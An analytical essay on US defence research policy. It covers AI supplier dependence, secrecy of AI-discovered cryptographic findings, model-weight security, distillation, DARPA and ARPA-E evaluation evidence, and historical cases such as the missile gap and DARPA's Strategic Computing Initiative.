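The Pentagon is right to worry about depending on a single supplier, but it could address this less drastically than by blacklisting a company. It could use several suppliers and agree on permitted uses before a model goes into service. It was already reducing its dependence by clearing more companies for its most secret networks. Blacklisting one company may make others more obedient, but it could also lead them to avoid military work or tell officials less about what their models can do. That has not happened with Anthropic, which reported its cryptographic findings to the government months after the designation. Still,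 the NSA would have known less about those findings if Anthropic had kept them to itself.

### Secrecy and openness

Classifying a discovery as secret works best when few people could repeat it, so it works badly for mathematics. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, invented a form of encryption that let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT published the same idea, now known as RSA, in 1977, and their version spread around the world. GCHQ seems to have made little use of its four-year lead.

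Classifying a company's discovery is also legally awkward. President Obama's 2009 classification order covers information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, which leaves out most of what a company discovers with its own money. This may be why the NSA asked for a pause instead of ordering one. Reuters could not establish how the NSA would enforce its proposed rules. One Reuters source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

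Since 1985, US policy under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 has been to leave the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify them when control is necessary. Fundamental research here means basic and applied work that scientists would normally publish. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel had found that open scientific exchange accounted for only a small part of the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring, and that the United States would do better to stay ahead than to restrict its results.

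Under this policy, universities can publish their research unless the government classifies it, and they know before accepting a grant whether it might. But officials wrote the policy when the government paid for much of the most important research. It does not cover a frontier company's own work, so a firm can keep a discovery secret for commercial reasons or publish it without asking anyone.

Openness helps rivals, but it also brings in people who can find mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes an argument from July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes in public, because the world is now choosing its next generation of encryption. That argument is stronger for systems nobody uses yet, such as HAWK, than for a system that protects millions of bank accounts and will take years to replace.

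### Protecting people, models and chips

Security checks on researchers can stop some spies, but they also exclude useful people. Since 2021 the US government has asked researchers to disclose foreign jobs and funding when they apply for federal grants. This seems reasonable, since funders can then ask about conflicts of interest. But criminal cases have sometimes gone badly wrong. In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with hiding ties to China, and a year later they dropped the case. Requiring clearances for work on AI cryptography would affect more people, because American companies employ foreign experts around the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to American staff.

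A model's weights deserve stronger protection than most research papers because someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, without having to understand how the developer made it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the think tank RAND, identified 38 distinct ways an attacker could try to steal them. Companies can limit the number of employees with access, keep the weights encrypted when not in use, and restrict how much data can leave the servers. The last measure slows theft over a network because the files are so large, though it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about three months at one megabit per second.

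Protecting model weights is a better first response to the fear of Chinese theft than pausing research in one subject. It makes researchers' work somewhat less convenient but, unlike a pause, does not limit what they can learn. It also protects all of the model's abilities, including those nobody has discovered yet.

Export controls work best on physical goods that few factories can make. In 2022, the United States began banning sales of the most advanced chips to China. The ban probably slowed Chinese companies by limiting the number and size of the models they could train, but DeepSeek's R1 showed that it also pushed engineers to use their chips better.

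On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. If officials nevertheless approved fewer open releases, American analysts would have fewer Chinese models to test and would know less about how far ahead or behind China was.

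### Distillation

Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, a rival can learn from its model's answers through distillation. The rival sends many thousands of questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model, called the student, to reproduce the rest. Suppose an answer consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on. Training reduces the student's loss,

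loss = −Σ ln p(tₖ | question, t₁ … tₖ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If p is 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, and if p is 90%, it adds only 0.1. The student gradually becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn to imitate that too.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation makes controls on chips insufficient, because a model trained on another model's answers needs much less data and computing power. Elbaum cites a model that Stanford researchers made in 2023 for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison is misleading because the researchers started with Llama's finished weights and used answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 covered only the last step. Distillation is a cheap way to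 improve a good model, but a developer still needs a good model first.

Besides having their models refuse dangerous requests, companies can make distillation harder by hiding the model's full reasoning, limiting how many questions each customer can ask, and closing accounts that seem to be collecting answers automatically. But a determined rival can still spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Only keeping the model from the public would protect it completely, and the company would then lose the income that pays for its next model.

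### How long an advantage lasts

A lead in research becomes a military advantage only when forces can use the technology. Suppose that the discoverer's armed forces need 18 months to field a new capability. A rival matches the discovery after 6 months and needs another 24 to field it. The discoverer's forces have it from month 18 and the rival's from month 30, so the advantage in use lasts 12 months:

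advantage = rival's lag + rival's fielding time − own fielding time
= 6 + 24 − 18 = 12.

Changing one or two of the numbers gives very different results:

| Case | Rival's lag | Rival's fielding time | Own fielding time | Advantage in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Secrecy doubles the lag | 12 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| The discoverer fields it twice as fast | 6 | 24 | 9 | 21 |
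| Secrecy doubles the lag but delays the discoverer's own fielding by 8 months | 12 | 24 | 26 | 10 |
| The rival steals the discovery at once | 0 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| The rival fields it twice as fast | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0 |

An extra month of lag adds the same amount to the discoverer's lead as a month saved in fielding. But for aircraft and other complicated equipment, fielding usually offers more months to save. In this example, immediate theft would halve the discoverer's advantage, while a rival that halved its own fielding time would eliminate it. Secrecy helps only if it delays the rival more than it delays the discoverer, and it often delays the discoverer because fewer engineers, testers and users can know about the work.

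For software, secrecy can matter more. If both sides can field a new hacking tool in one month and the rival is six months behind, the advantage lasts six months. Doubling the rival's lag would add six months, but halving the discoverer's fielding time would add only two weeks. Halving the discoverer's fielding time gains more than doubling the lag when the fielding time is more than twice the lag.

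A rival can also end the advantage by finding a countermeasure before it has the same capability. If the rival notices the new weapon on its first use and can defeat it within five months, the advantage lasts at most five months, however well the discoverer has protected its research.

When a company makes the breakthrough, its government loses time before fielding begins. If officials in the starting case heard about the discovery four months late, their forces would field it in month 22, and the advantage would fall from 12 months to eight. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to place liaison staff in frontier companies and arrange a period of exclusive access before a powerful new model goes on sale. If exclusive access delayed a rival's copy by three months, the advantage would grow by the same amount, provided the armed forces were ready to start work at once.

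Exclusive military access would be a poor choice for a model that is good at hacking. Banks, hospitals and software companies would need the same model to find their own weaknesses, and the longer the military kept it to itself, the longer they would be exposed to anyone who had developed a similar one. A limited release, like Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview, would work better, even though it would give the armed forces less of a head start.

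## Judging whether an agency has succeeded

An agency's success at preventing surprise is hard to judge because its record consists largely of things that did not happen. If an agency pays for a defence against a new weapon and no rival ever uses that weapon, outsiders can seldom tell whether the defence deterred the rival or the rival never wanted the weapon.

Created surprises are easier to see than prevented ones, but an agency's admirers choose which to mention. Bonvillian calls DARPA's record of technological advance unparalleled and supports this with a list of about a dozen fields, including the internet, satellite navigation and driverless cars. At the rate GAO recorded, about 30 completed programmes a year, DARPA would have finished about 1,800 in its first 60 years, and the list would look much the same whether most of the others had succeeded or failed. It is still some evidence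 of success, since the internet alone could outweigh a great many failures.

Some inventions would also have come without the agency. ARPA built the ARPANET, which sent data in small packets, but Paul Baran at RAND and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had each thought of the method independently. Somebody else would probably have built such a network within a few years, so ARPA mainly deserves credit for the time it saved. Saving a few years can matter a great deal in defence, because a country's lead over its rivals may be no longer than that.

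Secrecy adds a delay. An outsider judging DARPA in 1980 would have known almost nothing about its stealth aircraft. A legislator or an auditor with the right clearances can do better by asking:

- What did the agency expect rivals to achieve, how likely did it think this was, and when did it write that down? An auditor can score dated probabilities, but not a general claim to have seen something coming.
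- When a rival or a company last surprised the country, had the agency warned anyone or spent money on the problem?
- What became of every programme that ended in a given year? An agency that picks its own examples will pick good ones.
- Who else was working on each success, and how far behind were they?
- What happened to the best proposals that the agency turned down?
- How fast could it respond to a surprise tomorrow? The National Academies committee on the Army suggests rehearsing the response, as soldiers rehearse an operation, to expose gaps in plans and money.

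A single surprise does not prove that an agency has failed. The same committee describes an old disagreement about whether better intelligence and decisions can prevent surprise. It sided with those who think nobody can eliminate it, though it thought that the measures which help to prevent surprise also reduce its effects.

### Research on the ARPA model

Much of the best evidence comes from energy research. In 2009 the US Department of Energy set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), modelled on DARPA. ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal, then lets a programme director choose which to fund. Researchers can therefore compare the director's choices with those the experts would have made. DARPA's managers have the same freedom but need not ask for outside reviews, so researchers have much less to compare.

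*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) argues that such an agency should work best when it funds research with a practical mission, on a young technology with plenty of room to improve, in a field where good ideas have trouble reaching people who could fund or use them. Computing in 1962 fitted this description well. Large language models no longer do, because companies compete to fund them, but some neglected problems still fit, such as keeping a model reliable when an enemy attacks it. The paper gives a plausible explanation of DARPA's successes but does little to test it.

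*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined the proposals that ARPA-E received from 2009 to 2015. About half the projects it funded had scores too low to be chosen on expert reviews alone. Directors were more likely to pick a proposal when the reviewers disagreed about it, especially if at least one was enthusiastic, and they seemed to like proposals that reviewers called "creative". On short-term measures such as patents and publications, the low-scoring projects did as well on average as the rest.

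This suggests that giving one person the choice does little harm in the short term. It does not show that the directors chose better than the experts would have, because nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring projects would have achieved. Agencies fund odd ideas because they might eventually change an industry, and a few years of patents are not enough to tell whether they will. Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E funded.

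*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses ARPA-E's internal data to study how directors extend, shorten, enlarge, shrink or abandon projects already under way. Directors changed projects often, usually by altering the schedule, and reacted more strongly to poor results than to good ones. Projects whose schedules or budgets were cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. The cuts may have caused some of this shortfall, or directors may have cut projects that were already failing.

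This habit seems to conflict with other research on innovation. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) cites the economist Gustavo Manso, who argued that strict rules for ending failed work suit improving known technology, while searching for something new requires patience and a tolerance of failure. An agency can probably combine strict rules with tolerance if it ends failing projects without punishing the people who proposed them. This is much harder when a legislature treats every cancelled project as a scandal.

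### Comparing funded work with unfunded work

Goldstein also helped compare 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-energy firms. The funded start-ups patented at about twice the rate of similar firms, according to UMass Amherst. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected in Physics Today that the comparison left out start-ups that had grown out of university research the agency sponsored.

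ARPA-E's second full evaluation came out in August 2026. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that funded companies gained more patents and later investment than rejected applicants. According to Grist, $4 billion of grants led to more than 1,400 patents and $20 billion of further funding, and about 40% of grants drew other companies into the same technology.

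The five dollars of later investment for each dollar of grants is a cost, rather than a return, until a company makes something useful with it. Natron Energy, which had an ARPA-E grant for a new kind of battery, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024 and shut down the next year. The National Academies disclosed that ARPA-E paid for the evaluation and that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One of them advised a firm that invests in similar technologies, including some funded by ARPA-E. People with such ties know the field well, but an auditor would want to see how the figures change under less generous assumptions.

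Even an honest comparison with rejected applicants can mislead, because a good agency picks better companies. Imagine 100 applicants, of which 40 are strong, with a 40% chance of success, and 60 are weak, with a 10% chance. The agency funds 25, of which 20 are strong. If its money has no effect at all, the success rates will be

funded: (20 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1) / 25 = 34%

rejected: (20 × 0.4 + 55 × 0.1) / 75 = 18%.

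The useless grants would appear nearly to double a company's chances.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, since the two groups should be about equally good. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2021) makes this comparison for the US Air Force's small-business awards. When companies could propose any idea that might be useful to the Air Force, winning led to more venture capital and more military contracts. Winning an award for a technology the Air Force had specified had no measurable effect on either. This is some of the best evidence on defence research, and it supports DARPA's practice of describing a problem and leaving the solution open. But the awards were small, the companies close to the cut-off were not the strongest applicants, and a company can win a military contract without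 producing anything that would surprise a rival.

DARPA could produce better evidence about its own performance by scoring all its proposals, choosing by lottery among those close to the cut-off, and following the winners and losers for 15 years. The lottery would affect only the cases its managers found hardest to decide, though they might still dislike it.

### What the Army's research prepares it for

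An evaluator can also ask whether an organisation's research covers the threats it may face. The National Academies committee tried this with the US Army, whose research laboratory does about 90% of the Army's early-stage work. The laboratory's priorities are ten Essential Research Programs, on subjects such as AI for manoeuvre, electronic warfare and synthetic biology.

The committee wrote at least 29 fictional scenarios, some based on known threats and others meant to stretch the imagination. It then looked for technical fields that the scenarios and the programmes had in common. It judged the programmes sufficient for "the possible known futures", and picked 14 scenarios that might help the Army think about less familiar futures. It could not say whether any programme deserved more or less money, because that would have required details of individual projects.

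The reassuring half of this verdict rests on a lenient test, because a programme and a threat scenario can both involve a field as broad as AI without the programme doing anything about the threat. The committee's findings on how the Army chooses its research are more specific and more worrying. The committee found that Mad Scientist, an Army office that explores possible futures, had no discernible influence on the laboratory. A board of five people is mainly responsible for deciding which fields to drop. The laboratory's main aim is to get research to soldiers quickly, and the committee saw a continuing risk that this would push early research away from science and towards engineering. The first of the current programmes was due to expire in 2026, and the Army had not yet decided on the next generation of programmes.

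The Army is therefore preparing reasonably well for threats it already expects, which are the least likely to surprise it. The National Academies committee thinks a missed innovation is more likely to harm national security than a failed one. On that view, a very low failure rate should worry an auditor, because researchers may be attempting only what they know will work.

The committee believes private investment is orders of magnitude larger than the Army's in some of the ten areas. It wants the Army to check, for each project, whether its money would be better spent adopting what companies make. DARPA faces the same question in AI.

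### AI Next and large language models

DARPA has a strong claim to have helped create AI as a field. From the 1960s it funded the laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon where many early AI researchers trained. It cut back after disappointments in the 1970s and again after its Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, but it paid for research on speech and translation long before these technologies made money.

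Some of this work led fairly directly to today's models. Around 2001 IBM researchers, partly funded by DARPA, devised BLEU, which automatically scores translations by comparing them with human ones. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, and used BLEU scores to show how good it was. DARPA also had a programme called Deep Learning by about 2010, two years before Geoffrey Hinton's success with neural networks in Toronto.

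In September 2018 Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years for both new and existing programmes. DARPA divided the history of AI into waves. In the first, programmers wrote rules by hand, and in the second, machines learned statistical patterns from data. AI Next was meant to bring about a third, in which machines would understand context and explain their decisions. Walker argued that existing machines could not reason about context, and that it was impossible to train them for every eventuality.

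OpenAI had released its first GPT model three months earlier. It had 117 million parameters, and few people outside the field had heard of it. DARPA wanted systems that had common sense, could explain themselves, learned from fewer examples and resisted deception. It also wanted to automate office work such as vetting people for security clearances. The campaign's published aims did not include making models like GPT much larger.

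Some teams in DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme tried to build software that learned about objects and people as a baby does in its first 18 months, while others tried to learn everyday facts from the web. The programme helped to pay for WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two things fits a gap in a sentence. In 2019 people scored 94% and the best models scored at most 79%. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4, which nobody had designed specifically for common sense, scored 87.5%. Some researchers in the programme did use language models, but the largest gains came from an approach that DARPA had not made central.

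Other parts of the campaign have held up better. The explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, found that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. GARD, the programme on deception, gave the Pentagon tools for testing its systems. Language models are still unreliable in ways that matter to soldiers, as DARPA expected in 2018, but the agency, like most of the field, underestimated how far statistical learning could advance despite this.

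A shortage of money does not explain the mistake. Engineers at the cloud company Lambda estimated that the computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020, would cost about $4.6 million at commercial prices. AI Next would have spent that in about four days if its $2 billion were spread evenly over five years. The estimate leaves out salaries and failed attempts, and few university teams could have run a project that large, but DARPA could have afforded to try in 2019. Trying would have been harder by 2023, since OpenAI's chief executive put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, or about three months of AI Next's spending.

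This doesn't mean DARPA should have built a large language model, since companies built them anyway and its money might have changed little. But the agency is also supposed to prevent surprise, so it needed to foresee where the companies' work would lead. An auditor could check DARPA's internal advice from 2018 to 2022 for any warning to the Pentagon that models trained on text would soon write software and help with hacking. If there was one, AI Next looks like a sensible division of labour with industry; otherwise, DARPA failed at prevention even if it spent its research money well.

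DARPA's account of its own role has become more modest. In 2018 it presented itself as still leading innovation in AI. In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, it held workshops called AI Forward to look for new directions in theory, engineering and cooperation between people and machines. Since then, as with AI Forge, it has described its job as solving military problems that companies neglect. This role is reasonable for a body with a small fraction of the companies' computing power, but it is also convenient, because it excuses DARPA for not foreseeing what companies did first. A fair test would be to list the problems DARPA now calls neglected and check in five years how many of them companies have solved without its help.

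### Does it matter who invents first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that governments worry too much about who makes the breakthrough. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use but take decades to spread. He concludes that the country that adopts such a technology most widely gains the most power, wherever it was invented.

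Ding supports this with examples from three industrial revolutions. Britain rose in the first because it used iron machinery across many trades. Before the First World War, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in several kinds of electronics, while the United States used computers in more of its economy. He gives much of the credit to schools and institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

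Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), a study of electricity. They found that electricity's military effects were broad and slow to arrive, and that armed forces with a strong electrical industry to draw on gained the most. ARPA-E's history offers some support from another field. Many of its early grants went to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, but Grist attributes the collapse in panel and battery prices to China's enormous investment in factories.

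If Ding is right, an agency devoted to breakthroughs matters less than its reputation suggests, and an extra billion dollars might do more good if spent on training technicians and updating the computers on military bases. However, three revolutions are a small sample, and the United States had other advantages, including its size and its immigrants. Ding is also explaining economic leadership over decades, whereas a general may care about the next six months. Pursuing breakthroughs can also help spread technology. By paying for university laboratories, DARPA trained the people who later spread computing through the economy.

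Stealth is a good case for the other side, because a small number of aircraft gave the United States an ability that no rival had. The distance R at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on how strongly the aircraft reflects its signal, a quantity called the radar cross-section, σ. Other things being equal,

R = k × σ^(1/4),

where k depends on the radar. Because of the fourth root, modest improvements achieve little. Cutting the reflection by half reduces the range by only 16%, and cutting it to a tenth still leaves 56% of the range. Cutting it to a thousandth leaves 18%, and radars that used to cover a whole border then have wide gaps between them. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on such networks, and an aircraft like this could make much of that spending useless.

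The F-117 entered service in 1983, and the Air Force admitted its existence only in 1988. Iraq therefore knew about the aircraft when the Gulf War began in 1991 but could not stop it. According to the Air Force, F-117s flew 2% of the combat missions and struck about 40% of the strategic targets, and Iraq shot none of them down. The Air Force had bought only 59 of the aircraft. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, did not enter service until 2017, 34 years after the F-117, whereas leads in AI now last months.

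The Air Force's figures somewhat overstate the aircraft's performance. In 1997 GAO estimated that between 41% and 60% of the F-117's bombs had hit their targets, while the Pentagon had reported 80%. The coalition was also so much stronger than Iraq that it would almost certainly have won without stealth, though probably more slowly and with more losses. The F-117 never flew in war against the Soviet defences it was built to defeat. It also needed laser-guided bombs, careful planning and pilots trained to fly at night, so even this breakthrough depended on skills the Air Force had built up over years.

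Historians could test the two views more fairly by choosing cases before looking at who won. Useful cases are those where one country invented a weapon and another used it more widely or better. Britain, for instance, introduced the tank in 1916, but Germany used tanks best in 1940. A long list of such cases would show how often the inventor's lead mattered, and whether it mattered more for specialised weapons like stealth aircraft than for general technologies like radio.

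The armed forces could test Ding's view by giving similar units the same exercise. Some units would use the newest AI model and others one that was six months old, and half of each group would train for a day beforehand and the other half for three months. If units with the older model and three months of training beat units with the newer model and a day of training, the result would support Ding's view and give the Pentagon reason to move money from research to training. The experiment wouldn't measure the value of advances that need very few users. A team that used AI to find a way to break a rival's encryption, for example, could read the rival's messages even if nobody else in the armed forces had ever used AI.

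## Past fears compared with what rivals were doing

American officials both overestimated and underestimated rivals during the twentieth century. Overestimating a rival wastes money and may alarm it, while underestimating it leaves the country unprepared. In four famous cases, historians can now compare what officials feared with what the rival was doing.

### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin, and physicists in several countries soon realised that a bomb might be possible. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. By the summer of 1940 it also controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which is useful in some nuclear reactors. Scientists who had fled the Nazis knew how good their former colleagues were and assumed that Germany had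 a head start, but they had very little information about the German work.

The German army did start a uranium project in 1939. But its physicists could not promise a bomb in time to affect the war, and in 1942 the army gave up control of the project. It continued as small-scale research on reactors, but the project's scientists never built one that could sustain a chain reaction.

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project soon afterwards because the fear of a German bomb no longer justified it. Almost everyone else stayed, and the following August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

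The fear that Hitler alone would have atomic bombs was still reasonable in 1941, because even a small chance of it could justify a very expensive precaution. It was harder to defend in 1944, when the Allies could have checked it against better evidence.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

After the war, American officials instead underestimated their rival. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore and advanced industry. Some of the project's scientists had warned in June 1945 that the Soviets could do it within a few years.

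In a July 1948 memorandum, the director of central intelligence, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years before the most probable date and less than a year before the earliest. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the memorandum but write that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, which appears to overstate the error.

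Stalin had ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima. His scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it and spied for the Soviet Union. They copied the design closely. Soviet mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied much of the uranium that Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked.

The United States learned of the Soviet test quickly because the Air Force had begun flying aircraft with filters that could catch radioactive dust. One of the aircraft picked up debris within days, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts had circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

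Until then, American planners had counted on the United States remaining the only nuclear power for several more years. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Langan Riekhof and Lin consider the Soviet test one of several influences on that decision.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and two months later it launched Sputnik. In 1958 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s, far more than the United States then planned to have. Politicians and journalists called the difference the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

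The evidence for a missile gap was thin. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, attributes the fear of one to Soviet secrecy and deceptive announcements, limited intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of Soviet tests. According to the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), analysts began late in 1959 to base their missile estimates on how many launchers the Soviets might have. This was a better method, because a missile was no threat without a launcher, but the analysts had not found the launchers either. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* shows that they nevertheless advised planners to assume that the first ICBMs, perhaps ten of them, had been ready for use by 1 January 1960.

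In June 1961 the CIA (1961) still could not confirm any ICBM launch site outside the Soviet test range, though it thought there was reasonably good evidence for at least two to four. According to the military writer Gresham, the same estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at 50 to 100.

Three months later, analysts knew of five confirmed or possible sites and had ruled out many others, largely thanks to photographs from the new Corona reconnaissance satellites. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that they cut their estimate sharply. The Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed, because he thought the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125.

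| Soviet ICBM force in 1961 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50 to 100 missiles |
| Air Force intelligence | About 50 launchers |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Missiles at Plesetsk, the only operational base | 4 |

The last figure comes from Weapons and Warfare, a popular history website, but it matches what historians generally report. The Soviets could also have fired a missile or two from their test range. Even the lowest American estimate was therefore somewhat too high.

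Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. Meanwhile they deployed medium-range missiles, and by September 1961 they had about 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Europe. American analysts had counted these fairly well, but admitted that month that they had underestimated how many of them Soviet planners wanted. British analysts, working from much the same raw intelligence, were more accurate about the ICBMs but did relatively badly on the shorter-range missiles, apparently because they had started from different assumptions.

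Fear of Soviet missiles led the Pentagon to accelerate Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, in early 1958. According to Lehman, the Navy cut an attack submarine in two while it was under construction and inserted a section with 16 missile tubes. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960, about five years sooner than an entirely new design would have allowed.

The American nuclear build-up continued after the United States learned in 1961 that it was not behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Bird and Bird conclude that there was a missile gap, but in favour of the United States. By Lehman's figures, the American stockpile grew from 5,543 nuclear weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967, though fear of a missile gap was only one cause of this growth.

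### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation, a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, and many Americans expected them to do the same in AI. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued this in a 1983 book, and Feigenbaum repeated it to Congress. He suggested DARPA, which had funded his research for years, as one of the bodies that could respond.

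Congress was easy to persuade. When DARPA asked for $50 million to start a programme of its own, a senior congressional aide told the agency's director, Robert Cooper, that it should spend much more.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of that programme, reports that DARPA's leaders did not share the alarm about Japan that they were using. Cooper and Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, visited Japan and decided that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper told the historians. Kahn mainly wanted to rebuild computer research in universities, which he thought had been short of money since the mid-1970s. His first proposal, in 1982, justified the spending by competition with Japan, but his draft of May 1983 named the Soviet Union as the rival.

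Cooper said this about ten years later, when it was easy to claim that he had never been worried. Some experts were sincerely alarmed, including Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory. But a document from the time shows Kahn switching from one rival to another, which suggests that he wanted the research more than he feared any particular country.

DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew its funding before they finished. They never had full access to the agency's files. Their account is probably more independent than an official history would have been, but it may have gaps.

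### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Strategic Computing cost DARPA about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, on top of its ordinary spending on computers. Kahn imagined the programme as a pyramid in which better chips would make faster computers possible, faster computers would run better AI, and military uses would follow. He did not want to predict which uses. Cooper thought Congress would never pay for such a vague promise, so the final plan had a timetable and three applications, one for each of the main armed services.

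DARPA planned an autonomous land vehicle for the Army that would drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find a target and report back. Its vision system was to carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when ordinary computers managed 30 to 40 million. The Army saw no pressing need for a robot vehicle and committed no money to its early development, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official who helped to define the applications, asked experts in computer vision what the vehicle could achieve by when. He thought their answers too cautious and raised them by about 20%.

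DARPA's autonomous vehicle for the Army avoided obstacles in tests in 1987, but its vision software could not reliably interpret its camera images, and DARPA cancelled it. Carnegie Mellon University continued with a research vehicle called NavLab. NavLab never did what DARPA had promised the Army vehicle would do, but it could do far more than any autonomous vehicle of 1983.

The Air Force's application was the pilot's associate, a set of programs to help a fighter pilot plan, monitor the aircraft's systems and choose tactics. Engineers built it from expert systems, which apply long lists of if-then rules taken from human specialists. When Lockheed demonstrated it in a simulator in March 1988, it diagnosed a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evading an attack, but it needed 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight. Faster computers could solve that problem, but it was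 harder to fix the conflicting advice that the separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot and the software's inability to recognise certain manoeuvres. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a real cockpit.

The Navy's battle management software worked. DARPA installed it in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the software could do in 90 minutes some ship-readiness work that had taken the staff 15 hours. A companion system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, although many of its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances and had to build it with made-up data.

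The Air Force had wanted its system too, and put its own laboratory in charge of much of the work, so user demand does not explain the whole difference. The Navy's task was also easier, because a planner in an office can wait an hour for an answer and the information about the fleet's own ships was already in a database.

### Why DARPA cut the programme, and what lasted

Strategic Computing ran short of money early. In the first half of 1986, DARPA's main computing office lost 31% of its budget for that year, partly because of a new law to reduce the federal deficit, and its share of the programme's funding fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. Cooper had left in 1985, and his successors favoured other projects, such as an aircraft that might fly into orbit. Managers postponed buying new computers, so some applications never received the faster machines their designers had expected.

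In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the computing office. He thought AI was possible in theory, but that computers were too slow and existing methods did not work on larger problems. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which would be no easier with more rowers. He cut funding for AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million by 1989. He spent more on parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, and began funding work on neural networks. This turned out to be a good choice, because neural networks eventually succeeded where expert systems had failed, once much faster parallel computers were available.

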